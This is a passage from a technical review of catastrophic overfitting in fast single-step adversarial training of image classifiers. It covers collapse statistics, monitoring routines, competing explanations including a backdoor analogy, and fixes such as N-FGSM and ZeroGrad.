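A second attack step postpones the collapse but doesn't rule it out. The two low PGD-2 averages have standard deviations of 13 to 14 points, so the outcome depended on the random seed. The 18.50% for free training on SVHN comes from a different failure, in which all five networks predicted the same class for every image.

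The perturbation size at which training collapses depends on the dataset. On SVHN, all the methods performed about equally well up to 4/255, compared with 6/255 on CIFAR-10, and a random start that was safe at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 gave 0% accuracy on SVHN. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, and reached 42.1% and 30.6% accuracy under the same test. Gradient alignment declined gradually. At 6/255, plain FGSM still worked, reaching 20.6%, but the version with a random start collapsed after about three epochs and ended at 0.1%. This reverses the order seen on CIFAR-10, but it may be due to chance, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not have the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs with other seeds.

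The largest step size that avoids collapse depends on the training schedule. Wong and colleagues' recommended step of 1.25 times the budget works at 8/255 with their 30-epoch cyclic schedule. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150, and found that any step larger than the budget led to collapse at 8/255. At 16/255, the limit was half the budget. On their schedule, plain FGSM training failed above 5/255, one level lower than in the shorter runs, and at 8/255 it collapsed around epoch 13.

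No one can yet predict exactly when a run will collapse, or even whether a borderline run will. On CIFAR-10, a newer single-step method from Pan collapsed in two of four runs that differed only in random seed.

### Robust overfitting

A slow loss of robustness is usually a sign of robust overfitting rather than catastrophic overfitting. In robust overfitting, accuracy under attack drifts downwards on test images as training continues, but stays higher on the training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to it in 2020. It affects multi-step training too, so the last network in a long PGD run is often not the best one.

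Running PGD on training images as well as test images helps distinguish a collapse from robust overfitting. After a collapse, the attack succeeds on both sets, whereas in robust overfitting it succeeds more often on test images than on training images. FGSM accuracy also helps distinguish the two, since it jumps in a collapse.

Preventing the collapse doesn't prevent the smaller loss of robustness that can come with longer training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion extended FGSM training from 30 epochs to as many as 200, using a penalty that keeps gradients aligned. None of these runs collapsed, but the longer ones were slightly less robust on test images and slightly more accurate on unaltered images.

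### Monitoring a run

Wong and colleagues check for collapse at the end of each epoch with a 5-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images. With their batch size of 128, this takes less than 1% of the computation in an epoch of FGSM training on CIFAR-10. The check detected the collapses in their experiments, but Pan's result with three steps suggests that five may be barely enough. PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images is safer and takes about a tenth of an epoch's computation.

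The larger sample also makes the accuracy estimate less noisy. At 45% accuracy, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 images and 4.4 points with 128. An alarm set at 8 points would therefore be reasonable for the larger sample, but could go off by chance on a single batch of 128.

Pan set the threshold at 8 points below the best accuracy so far. In 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never dipped by more than 6.5 points, while in the first bad epoch of every observed collapse it fell by at least 9.6. Those healthy runs used Pan's method, which is more elaborate than plain FGSM, so accuracy may fluctuate more under other recipes. For plain FGSM, the exact threshold hardly matters, because a collapse lowers accuracy by about 40 points.

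Another sign of collapse is a fall in the ratio of the loss on the altered images to the loss on the originals, which Vivek and Babu (2020) track in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*. The ratio should stay above 1, since an attack is supposed to raise the loss. When they trained a small network on MNIST with FGSM, the ratio rose at first, then fell rapidly and dropped below 1 after about 2,000 updates. With multi-step training, it rose and levelled off. Plain FGSM training already computes both losses, so the ratio can be logged for every batch with almost no extra computation. However, the evidence comes from handwritten digits, and the slow DeepFool collapse shows that not every failure looks alike, so the ratio is better used alongside PGD than in place of it.

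A sensible routine for a CIFAR-10 run would be:

1. For every batch, log the ratio of the two losses. If it stays below 1, run PGD immediately.
2. After every epoch, run PGD-10 on the same 1,000 held-out images, and on a batch of training images. Record accuracy under FGSM and on unaltered images too.
3. Save the weights whenever held-out PGD accuracy reaches a new high.
4. If that accuracy falls 8 points below its best, compare it with the other readings. Low PGD accuracy on the training batch and a jump under FGSM mean a collapse.
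5. When training ends, run AutoAttack on the saved network, using test images that played no part in choosing it.

Computing the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions on one batch in every 50 can also give an earlier warning, and adds about 10% to the computation. In Pan's runs, the cosine fell from about 0.8 to 0.3 before the collapse, leaving only a few hundred batches to react. No one has tested a threshold across different training methods.

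Numerical precision and random number use can both distort the measurements. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained in half precision but tested in single precision, because rounding errors in the gradients can make a network look more robust than it is. Pan found that adding checks within an epoch changed which seeds collapsed, because the checks used random numbers that training would otherwise have drawn. Giving the checks their own random number generator should avoid this.

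The final test is necessary because held-out PGD accuracy can also be misleading. One of Pan's collapsed networks scored 43.2% on validation images under PGD-10 but 7.5% under AutoAttack. Its cosine of 0.055 was a clear sign of collapse. Another collapsed network had 59.2% validation accuracy under PGD-10 and a cosine of 0.854, which looked healthy, but it scored 25.6% on test images under 50-step PGD and 7.6% under AutoAttack. Pan thinks this network had memorised the validation data, and knows of no validation measure that would have caught the problem. However, its accuracy on unaltered test images was 92.6%, compared with about 80% for healthy runs of the same method, so an unexpectedly high score on unaltered images is a reason to test more thoroughly.

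### What early stopping saves and costs

The simplest response to a collapse is to stop training and keep the last robust weights, because a network hardly ever recovers by itself under plain FGSM training. In Wong and colleagues' two collapsed runs, stopping this way preserved about 40% robust accuracy and shortened training from about 12 minutes to 8 or 9.

Networks saved by early stopping are clearly worse than ones that never collapsed. Over five runs at 8/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion obtained 36.4% robust accuracy with plain FGSM and early stopping, compared with 45.6% for FGSM with a random start. At 16/255, where FGSM with a random start also fails, it reached 22.2% with early stopping, while PGD-10 training reached 30.7% under the same stopping rule.

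Accuracy on unaltered images is also lower, at 71% for Wong and colleagues' stopped networks compared with 84% for their best FGSM run. The cyclic schedule probably contributes, because these runs stopped about two thirds to three quarters of the way through, before the smallest and most precise updates. On CIFAR-10, where a full run takes minutes, starting again with a smaller step makes more sense than keeping such a network. Early stopping is more useful in a long run, where the saved weights may have taken days to compute.

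## Why robustness collapses

Suppose that the loss along the attack direction follows the curve

$$L(t)=0.1+8t(1-t),\qquad 0\le t\le 1,$$

where t = 0 is the original image and t = 1 is the image after a full FGSM step. The slope at t = 0 is 8, so a straight line predicts a loss of 8.1 at t = 1. The true loss there is 0.1, the same as at the start. The maximum is 2.1, at t = 0.5. With the usual loss, this means that the network gives the correct class a probability of about 90% at both ends and 12% in the middle.

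A search in steps a quarter the size of FGSM's finds the peak in the loss. After one step, the loss is 1.6 and the slope is still positive, so the search continues. After two steps, the loss is 2.1 and the slope is zero. FGSM's single full step goes past the peak and lands on an image that is no harder for the model than the original. Training on that image is almost the same as ordinary training, and does little to reduce the high loss between the two images.

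Lin, Yu and Liu (2023), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, found that the attack step lowers the loss on some training images instead of raising it.

The curve shows how a network can resist FGSM without being robust, but not why a loss that stayed nearly straight for many epochs suddenly bends. Researchers have looked for the cause in the shape of the loss, the length of the attack step, the training images and the network's weights.

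### Loss of local linearity

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the failure of FGSM to the loss function becoming locally nonlinear, which they measure by gradient alignment. To see how this happens, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 at 10/255 with a single convolutional layer of four filters, which are small grids of weights that slide over the image and each respond to a particular pattern. This network collapsed in the same way as the 18-layer one, so the collapse requires neither depth nor a huge number of weights.

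After the collapse, one of the four filters had become a version of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies fine-grained noise. Its weights and the weights applied to its output had grown much larger than the others. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse.

The filter does this damage through the ReLU units, which pass on only positive numbers. On an unaltered image, the filter's output is negative almost everywhere, so most of its units are off. A little random noise switches nearly half of them on. For a network with a single filter, gradient alignment is

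$$\cos=\frac{\sum_i u_i^2\,a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2 a_i\;\sum_i u_i^2 b_i}},$$

where aᵢ is 1 if the unit for patch i is on in the original image and 0 if it is off, bᵢ is the same for the noisy copy, and uᵢ is the weight on that unit's output. If all the output weights are equal, and 1% of units are on in the original but 50% in the copy, the cosine can't exceed √(0.01/0.5), or about 0.14.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also proved that training starts from a favourable position. For a single-layer network with random initial weights, many filters and many patches, gradient alignment is at least

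$$\max\left\{1-\sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\langle w/\|w\|,\,z\rangle^2/\varepsilon^2}\right]^{1/2},\;0.5\right\},$$

where w is a random filter and z an image patch. The inner product is the filter's response to the patch, with the filter scaled to unit length. If every response were three times the budget ε, noise would rarely switch a unit, and the bound would be 0.98. Even with an unlimited budget, alignment can't start below 0.5. In their 18-layer network it started at 0.85. This helps to explain why FGSM training works at first.

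Local linearity may also explain why the choice of norm matters. In *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Mehouachi and Jabari observed that with small perturbations, collapse occurs mainly under l-infinity rather than l2 budgets. On CIFAR-10, an FGSM step of 8/255 is more than three times as long as a common l2 budget allows, so the linear approximation of the loss must hold over a much longer distance.

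A network can be robust without being locally linear. Sivashankar and Selvam (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, trained a five-layer network with FGSM at 16/255. Its robustness kept rising after local linearity had fallen considerably. Robustness later declined, then recovered between epochs 20 and 60 while local linearity was close to zero. When they added a penalty that kept gradients aligned, robustness didn't decline at all. High local linearity therefore seems sufficient but not necessary to prevent the collapse. The network was small and performed much worse than the usual ones, so these results cast some doubt on the local-linearity explanation but don't refute it.

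A more serious gap is that Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks. They explain well why FGSM stops working once the loss is no longer locally linear, but not what causes it to lose that linearity during training.

### Training only at the full perturbation

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, attribute the collapse to the fixed size of the attack. FGSM training uses only full-size perturbations, so it doesn't keep the loss low for smaller perturbations in the same direction. The model can then misclassify images in a region between the original image and the fully perturbed one. They call this decision boundary distortion.

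To measure it, they take images that the network classifies correctly both before and after a full FGSM step. Distortion is the share of these images that the network misclassifies somewhere in between, tested at 100 points. They trained a network for 200 epochs at 8/255 with the random-start recipe and tracked distortion alongside accuracy under PGD-7:

- At epoch 22, distortion appeared and PGD accuracy fell sharply.
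- Around epoch 45, distortion disappeared and PGD accuracy recovered.
- Around epoch 72, distortion returned and PGD accuracy collapsed for good.

During the final collapse, PGD's perturbations became smaller on average, and the squared norm of the input gradient rose to about 35 times its earlier value. Networks trained with either of two multi-step methods never showed distortion.

The temporary recovery is good evidence that distortion and collapse go together, but it doesn't show that one causes the other. Two other results suggest that fixed length isn't the root cause:

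- Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran PGD-10 training at 8/255 but pushed every value of each perturbation to the edge of the budget. All the perturbations then had full length, yet the networks reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training and 0% for FGSM.
- One-step DeepFool training, in which the step length varies from image to image, also collapses, as Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found.

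Full-length perturbations therefore seem harmless when the attack finds a good direction. The PGD experiment also counts against an early suggestion by Wong and colleagues that a random start helps by making the perturbations more varied, because the modified attack used only the corners of the allowed set.

Teymourian and colleagues call their broader version of the idea epsilon overfitting. They argue that fixed perturbation directions, as well as fixed lengths, make the collapse worse, and that varying the perturbations improves robustness across datasets and network designs. This account fits the evidence better, but it explains which conditions make a collapse more likely rather than what starts it.

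### Useful features that are not robust

A feature is any pattern in an image that helps predict its class. Some features are easy to learn but not robust, because an attacker can erase or reverse them within the budget. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) suspected that the collapse lets a network fall back on such features.

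No one can list all the robust and non-robust features of real photographs, so researchers added their own. They gave each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes a pattern of broad light and dark areas, in which every value is +1 or −1. They multiplied the pattern by a strength β and added it to every image of that class. At β = 8/255, the pattern moves each pixel value up or down by 8 levels on the 0–255 scale.

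They trained an 18-layer network on these images with FGSM at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, at which it doesn't collapse on the original images. The result depended on the strength of the pattern:

- When β was much smaller than the budget, the network ignored the patterns and was about as robust as usual.
- When β was much larger than the budget, the network relied on the patterns and was highly robust.
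- When β was close to the budget, the network collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero.

The middle case is hard because an attacker with a budget of 6 levels can reduce the pattern from β = 8 levels to 2, and light and dark areas in the photograph can then mask it. A robust network therefore has to combine the pattern with other features of the image, whereas an ordinary network can rely on the pattern alone.

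Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested which features the networks used by showing them images with the correct patterns, with no patterns and with patterns from the wrong classes. After ordinary training, accuracy was nearly perfect with the correct patterns, no better than chance without patterns and close to zero with the wrong ones. The PGD-trained network used both the patterns and the photographs. The FGSM-trained network also used both until about epoch 8, when its robustness collapsed and it began to behave like the ordinarily trained network.

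They also measured the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes in the most curved direction around an image. Curvature rose steeply in the early epochs under both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off under PGD but kept rising under FGSM and ended 100 times higher. Before the collapse, FGSM perturbations partly followed the added patterns. Afterwards the perturbations looked like noise, even though the network now depended almost entirely on the patterns.

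The best evidence comes from a control experiment in which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed from each photograph everything that overlapped mathematically with the added patterns, so the two kinds of feature could no longer interfere. Training then didn't collapse at any combination of strength and budget they tested, and curvature stayed low. They conclude that the network increases the curvature of its loss to combine easy features with harder ones. This curvature makes FGSM ineffective, and without an effective attack, training no longer stops the network from dropping the harder features.

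Researchers also induced collapses on CIFAR-100, SVHN and two collections of larger images, with a wider network, under l2 budgets and with random patterns. On ImageNet-100, one of the collections of larger images, even PGD failed to find adversarial examples after the collapse, but AutoAttack found them.

It is less certain that the same thing happens on unmodified photographs. In an ordinary collapse on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, curvature follows a similar course. Removing fine detail from the images raised the robust accuracy of FGSM training at that budget from 0.0% to 47.0%, close to the 49.7% for PGD training on the same images, but at 16/255 it was still 0.0%. A simpler explanation for the improvement at 8/255 could be that the images have less fine detail for something like a Laplace filter to amplify. No one has identified the natural features that would act as the added patterns do.

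Two other papers support a role for features and data. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) compares networks by how strongly an update on one image affects the output for another. By this measure, FGSM-trained networks that have collapsed resemble ordinary networks rather than PGD-trained ones. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) groups CIFAR-10 training images by the size of their input gradients and trains on each group separately. As the step size increases, networks trained on the large-gradient groups collapse first, so whether a given training method works can depend on the images used.

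### Shortcuts in the early layers

In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for the part of the network that changes when robustness collapses. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 with the random-start recipe, then added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time and measured how much the loss changed. At the point of highest robustness, the early layers were less sensitive to noise than the late ones. When the collapse began, the early layers became sensitive first, and by the end they were the most sensitive.

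The largest singular values of the early layers nearly tripled. A singular value measures how much a layer amplifies one pattern in its input, so this suggests that a few patterns had come to dominate. Lin and colleagues call the result a pseudo-robust shortcut, meaning a route through the network that resists FGSM attacks without providing general robustness.

Deleting small weights from the first five layers of a collapsed network made almost no difference. Deleting the largest 10% reduced accuracy under FGSM by 22 percentage points and raised accuracy under PGD to 2.65%. Doing the same in layers 14 to 17 had less effect.

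This is good evidence that large early weights help the network resist FGSM, but much weaker evidence that they suppress real robustness. A network that gave the same answer for every CIFAR-10 image would score 10% under any attack, so 2.65% is hardly a recovery. A collapsed network may have little robustness left to suppress.

### A pattern that acts like a backdoor

Kurakin and colleagues attributed label leaking to a network's ability to infer the correct label from the pattern FGSM adds. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) develops a related idea called self-fitting. A one-step perturbation contains information about both the image and the network that produced it, and the network learns to recognise the information about itself.

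*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) compares this to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a small pattern, the trigger, in some of the training images so that the trained network gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. A related technique makes data "unlearnable" by adding such patterns to all the training images without changing their labels. The network learns the patterns instead of the images and fails on unaltered ones. Zhao and colleagues argue that FGSM perturbations contain a weak trigger of this kind for each class.

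One attempt to prevent the collapse trains the network to forget the triggers. It keeps a running average of the FGSM sign pattern for each class and adds a loss term that pushes new patterns away from that average. Without this term, an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 with the random-start recipe ended at 0.00% accuracy under 50-step PGD. With it, the network reached 21.00% and didn't collapse.

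They then repaired collapsed networks with methods for removing backdoors. Each repair consists of one epoch of training on unaltered images, after which adversarial training continues. The table also covers FGSM-MEP, a one-step method whose starting perturbation comes from attacks in earlier epochs. It gives the number of stable runs out of three:

| Repair after the collapse | Random-start FGSM | FGSM-MEP |
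|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Train all layers | 3 | 3 |
| Train only the first layers | 0 | 1 |
| Reset and freeze the first layers, train the rest | 3 | 1 |
| Reset the first layers, then train all layers | 3 | 3 |

When random-start FGSM training was successfully repaired, the models ended with about 15% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0% without repair. However, Zhao and colleagues report that the collapse tends to recur after such repairs.

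These results are consistent with a backdoor, but other explanations are possible. An epoch on unaltered images could also undo another kind of shortcut or move the weights away from a bad region. Some other measurements fit the backdoor theory less well. In the collapsed networks, the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely, although a trigger should distinguish the classes. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger makes up only a small part of each perturbation.

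Collapsed networks contain outlier weights, whose size is far from their layer's average, and Zhao and colleagues found that penalising these outliers prevents the collapse. They then applied the same penalty to ordinary training on unlearnable CIFAR-10 images, which are deliberately poisoned with added patterns. With patterns of 6/255, the penalty raised accuracy on unaltered images from 10.05% to 86.48%, almost as high as with adversarial training. With patterns of 8/255, it raised accuracy from 9.85% to only 46.57%, while adversarial training reached 86.32%. The penalty therefore counters both collapse and poisoning, at least when the poisoning patterns are weak, which suggests that both problems involve a similar change in the weights.

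### Growth of the mixed Hessian

*A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2026) attributes the collapse to rapid growth of the mixed Hessian, the second derivative of the loss taken once with respect to the input x and once with respect to the weights θ:

$$M=\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x\,\partial\theta}.$$

If an update changes the weights by Δθ, the input gradient changes by about MΔθ, where M is this matrix. When M is large, a small update can redirect the attack. For example, suppose the loss has a slope of 0.5 at one pixel, and an update raises one weight by 0.01. If the matching entry of M is −10, the slope falls to 0.4 and FGSM still pushes the pixel in the same direction. If the entry is −100, the slope becomes −0.5 and FGSM pushes the pixel the other way.

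Some of Pan's measurements are consistent with this. In the two runs that Pan measured, the variance of the cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack rose 150- to 280-fold in the last 3,000 batches before the collapse. A growing mixed Hessian could produce such swings, though Pan did not measure the Hessian.

*A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting* introduces a penalty that stabilises the mixed Hessian. With this penalty, single-step training doesn't collapse and matches or exceeds the robustness of multi-step training. This result alone is weak evidence about the cause of collapse, because penalties on misaligned gradients and on outlier weights also prevent it. The new penalty also improves multi-step training, so it probably does more than prevent collapse. The account must also explain why the mixed Hessian grows. One reason could be the need to combine different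 features.

### Drift that the training loss barely registers

In November 2026, Pan asked how the training loss changes between robust and collapsed weights. During the plain FGSM runs on an 18-layer network, Pan also kept an exponential moving average (EMA) of the network's weights. The averaged weights stayed at 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 as the weights being trained collapsed.

Pan then took 12 pairs of average weights w̄ and current weights w, saved 100 batches apart around the collapse, and tested networks on the straight line between them:

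$$w(\alpha)=\bar w+\alpha\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

At each point, Pan recomputed the FGSM attack and measured the training loss and the accuracy under PGD-10. Along every path, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. On the six paths that ended in collapsed weights, the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness, most of it beyond α = 0.6. A network that started with 45% accuracy under PGD-10, for example, would fall to between 10% and 14%.

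Pan concludes that training can't correct the change. Weight updates follow the slope of the training loss, which is almost flat in this direction, so the random noise of training can make the weights drift. The average of the weights changes more slowly and stays robust for longer, so Pan's fix is to reset the weights to that average.

Part of this stability may just be a delay. Pan's average mainly reflects roughly the last 2,000 updates, while the collapse takes about 100 updates. In a benchmark, the averaged weights also collapsed in 4 of 11 CIFAR-10 runs, between 6 and 24 epochs after the current weights did.

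Pan's measurement helps explain why training doesn't reverse the collapse, but it is less able to explain why the collapse happens. Random noise should sometimes carry the weights back towards robustness, yet plain FGSM training at 8/255 collapses almost every time. Pan accepts that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent bias, strong enough to move the average eventually, but the source of that bias is still unexplained.

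### How the explanations fit together

Most of these accounts are compatible because they describe different stages of the same process. The need to combine easy and hard features explains why the network's loss becomes more curved. A growing mixed Hessian would describe how quickly the attack direction then changes. The breakdown of local linearity explains why FGSM stops finding harmful perturbations, and decision boundary distortion describes the result along the attack direction. The dominant filter in the four-filter network, the large early weights and the outlier weights may also be signs of the same change, but no one has measured all three in one network.

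The feature account has the strongest evidence because Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues could cause or prevent a collapse by changing only the images. The four-filter experiment is nearly as convincing, but only for the small network it used. Decision boundary distortion and Pan's weight drift mostly describe the collapse, although weight drift also gives a reason why the damage lasts.

Evidence conflicts on whether the collapse lowers the training loss. Shortcuts and triggers explain the collapse only if they make the training task easier, but Pan found that collapsed weights had no better training loss than the average. In plain FGSM training, though, the task clearly becomes easier, since accuracy under FGSM jumps during the collapse.

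Pan's method may hide some of this gain. Each path starts from the weight average, which usually has a lower loss than the current weights did before the collapse. Pan also used strong label smoothing, which trains the network to spread some probability over the wrong classes. With ten classes and Pan's setting, even a perfect network has a loss of about 1.5, while one that guesses evenly has a loss of 2.3. If Pan's measured loss includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change at 1.9 is about a sixth of the range between those two losses, which is small but not negligible over hundreds of updates.

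Pan also disagrees with Lin and colleagues about where the damage is. Pan found that eight late convolutional layers accounted for 58% of the total squared change in the weights during a collapse. However, the late layers of an 18-layer network hold more than 90% of its weights, so their share would have been even larger if every weight had changed equally. The early weights may therefore have changed more on average, as Lin and colleagues' results would suggest.

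The damage extends beyond a few layers. When Pan restored the parts of the network that had changed most to their earlier values, accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. Restoring a random selection of the same size lowered accuracy to 1.0%.

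## Fixes that change the perturbation

Single-step training collapses when FGSM stops finding perturbations that fool the model, so many researchers have tried to improve the attack while keeping its single gradient step. Their methods change where the step starts, how long it is or which pixel values it moves, and most need little extra computation. The simplest change is a random start, and researchers disagree about why it works.

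### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps by making the training examples more diverse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's PGD experiment is evidence against this, since their networks became just as robust when every value of the perturbation was at the edge of the budget.

They argue that the random start helps only because it makes the perturbation shorter. For an image with d values and a step size α of at most 2ε, the average l2 length of the perturbation is at most

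$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}},$$

and for images the average is very close to this limit. A plain FGSM perturbation has length √d·ε.

With the recommended step of 1.25ε, five in eight perturbation values end at the edge of the budget, where their square is ε². The others end between 0.25ε and ε, with an average square of about 0.44ε². The average square over all values is about 0.79ε², and its square root is about 0.89ε. At a budget of 8/255, the perturbation is therefore about as long as a plain FGSM step of 7/255.

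A shorter perturbation helps because the main error in FGSM's linear approximation grows with the square of the perturbation's length. Cutting the length to 0.89 times FGSM's reduces that error by about a fifth. The formula also fits the failures that Wong and colleagues saw with large steps. With a step of 2ε, every coordinate of the perturbation ends at ±ε, so the perturbation is as long as FGSM's and has no benefit over it.

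If only the perturbation's length matters, plain FGSM with a shorter step should do as well as FGSM with a random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks with a step of 7/255 and no randomness, and tested them at 8/255. Robust accuracy averaged 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. All these runs used early stopping, so they don't show whether the two methods are equally stable.

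Shortening the step has a limit, because the network never trains on changes near the edge of the budget.

The random start seems to do more than shorten the perturbation. It works on CIFAR-10 at budgets up to 9/255 and fails at 10/255. By the formula, its perturbations at 9/255 are as long as plain FGSM perturbations at 8/255, where plain FGSM collapses.

### Stronger noise without clipping

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found that much stronger noise prevents the collapse at larger budgets, even though it makes the perturbation longer. Their method, N-FGSM, works like this:

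1. Add noise to the image, with each entry uniform between −2ε and 2ε.
2. Compute the input gradient at the noisy image.
3. Move every value by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, without clipping the total change to the budget.
4. Update the weights on the result.

With a budget of 8 levels, a value that starts at +13 ends at +21 or +5, depending on the slope. The largest possible change is 24 levels, three times the budget.

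de Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as data augmentation, a random alteration of the training images that comes before the attack. In the usual recipe, the noise and the attack share one budget. A value that starts at +7 with a positive slope can move only one more level before clipping stops it. When they kept the clipping and increased the noise, the gradient step contributed less to the final perturbation and robust accuracy fell.

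If the noise and the step directions are roughly independent, an N-FGSM perturbation is about 1.5 times as long as FGSM's and 1.7 times as long as the random-start version's. The perturbed input is also a full FGSM step away from the point where the gradient was computed, just as in plain FGSM. N-FGSM should therefore collapse at least as easily as plain FGSM if the length explanation is right.

The step size has to suit the amount of noise. With noise up to ε and a step of 1.25ε, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 49.68%, but a step of 1.5ε reduced it to zero. Without noise, training collapsed even with larger steps. Noise alone, with no gradient step, gave no significant robustness to larger attacks.

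Why the noise works is still unclear. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss around images and found none of the distortion that follows a collapse, so the noise may keep the loss smooth. Teymourian and colleagues think more varied perturbations stop the network from adapting to one size of change. However, with 3,072 values per image, the overall length of an N-FGSM perturbation varies by only about 1%, so the variety must come from its direction and from the sizes of the changes to individual values.

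This makes the original diversity hypothesis partly plausible again. The PGD experiment shows that training can avoid catastrophic overfitting without diverse perturbations if the attack finds a good direction. With N-FGSM, the perturbations don't have to be short if there is enough noise.

On an 18-layer network, N-FGSM prevented catastrophic overfitting at every perturbation budget de Jorge and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. For SVHN at 12/255, they had to increase the noise to 3ε. N-FGSM also prevented it over a long training schedule, although robust overfitting still occurred.

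On ImageNet at 6/255, N-FGSM reached 17.12% robust accuracy and the random start 16.49%, while plain FGSM collapsed to 0.08%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had seen the opposite order, but they ran each method only once, so their result may have been due to chance.

N-FGSM's default settings don't work everywhere. On a wide 28-layer network, de Jorge and colleagues doubled the noise to 4ε for CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and shortened the step for SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255. Teymourian and colleagues found a clearer failure on PathMNIST, a collection of small images of colorectal tissue. At 8/255, N-FGSM scored 18.84% under PGD-10 and 1.90% under AutoAttack. Halving the step raised the PGD-10 score to 37.08%, but the same change on CIFAR-10 lowered the score from 48.73% to 39.84%.

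N-FGSM is also less robust than PGD-10 training, and the gap grows with the budget.

### Leaving out small gradients

FGSM moves a pixel value by the full budget even if its gradient is almost zero. A small gradient can easily change sign during the step, so some of these moves lower the loss. Golgooni and colleagues proposed ZeroGrad in 2021 to avoid such moves. As Teymourian and colleagues describe it, the method starts from random noise, computes the gradient, and sets its smallest entries to zero before taking the step. On CIFAR-10, the recommended setting zeroes the smallest 35% of entries and takes a step of 2ε with the rest.

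Suppose that moving a value by t changes the loss by

$$gt-\tfrac12 ct^2,$$

where g is the slope and c measures how quickly it falls. With c = 1 and t = 1, a slope of 2 raises the loss by 1.5, but a slope of 0.1 lowers it by 0.4. If many values have small slopes, the total effect of the step can be to lower the loss. Dropping those values leaves the moves that are more likely to do harm.

ZeroGrad may also benefit from shorter perturbations. With the usual clipping, a step of 2ε moves 65% of the values to ±ε, while the other 35%, whose gradients are zeroed, stay at their random starting points. The resulting perturbation is about 0.88 times as long as FGSM's, almost the same as with the recommended random start. Without the zeroing, a step of 2ε would make the perturbation as long as FGSM's.

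When de Jorge and colleagues tuned ZeroGrad's threshold separately for each dataset and budget, the method avoided catastrophic overfitting in all their tests on an 18-layer network. It was less robust than N-FGSM, especially at large budgets. With the recommended threshold, Teymourian and colleagues obtained 43.05% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but a wide network with the same setting collapsed to 0.00% in all three runs. On PathMNIST, they tried thresholds that zeroed between 35% and 90% of the gradient entries, and the best network reached only 16.42% under PGD-10.

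A related method, MultiGrad, doesn't need a threshold. It computes gradients from three random starts and perturbs only the input values whose gradients have the same sign in all three. This takes more computation and about three times the memory. In tests by Teymourian and colleagues on CIFAR-10, its accuracy under PGD-10 was 48.22% at 8/255 and 36.65% at 12/255, but 0.00% at 16/255.

### Changing the norm of the attack

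A smoother way to reduce the effect of small gradients is to change the norm that limits the attack. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, use lp norms, which raise the size of each change to the power p, add the results and take the p-th root. The l2 norm is the case p = 2, and the l-infinity norm is the limit as p grows. For a budget ε in the lp norm, the best single step on a straight-line loss is

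$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

With slopes of 0.5, −2 and 0.1, the formula gives these changes:

| p | Slope 0.5 | Slope −2 | Slope 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24ε | −0.97ε | 0.05ε |
| 4 | 0.60ε | −0.96ε | 0.35ε |
| 32 | 0.95ε | −0.99ε | 0.90ε |
| Infinity (FGSM) | ε | −ε | ε |

Mehouachi and Jabari tried different values of p on CIFAR-10, with a wide 28-layer network and ε = 8/255. Networks trained with p of 32 or more were more robust at first but could still collapse, later than with FGSM. Lower values prevented collapse but left networks less robust to l-infinity attacks.

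Lowering p also shortens the perturbation. If the loss gradient were equal in size for all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value would move by 0.78ε at p = 32 but only 0.13ε at p = 4. Part of both the benefit and the loss of robustness may therefore come from the shorter perturbation, as with a shorter FGSM step.

Their adaptive method chooses p from how concentrated the gradient is. They measure this with a participation ratio, an idea they take from quantum mechanics:

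$$\mathrm{PR}_1=\frac{\left(\sum_i |g_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i g_i^2}.$$

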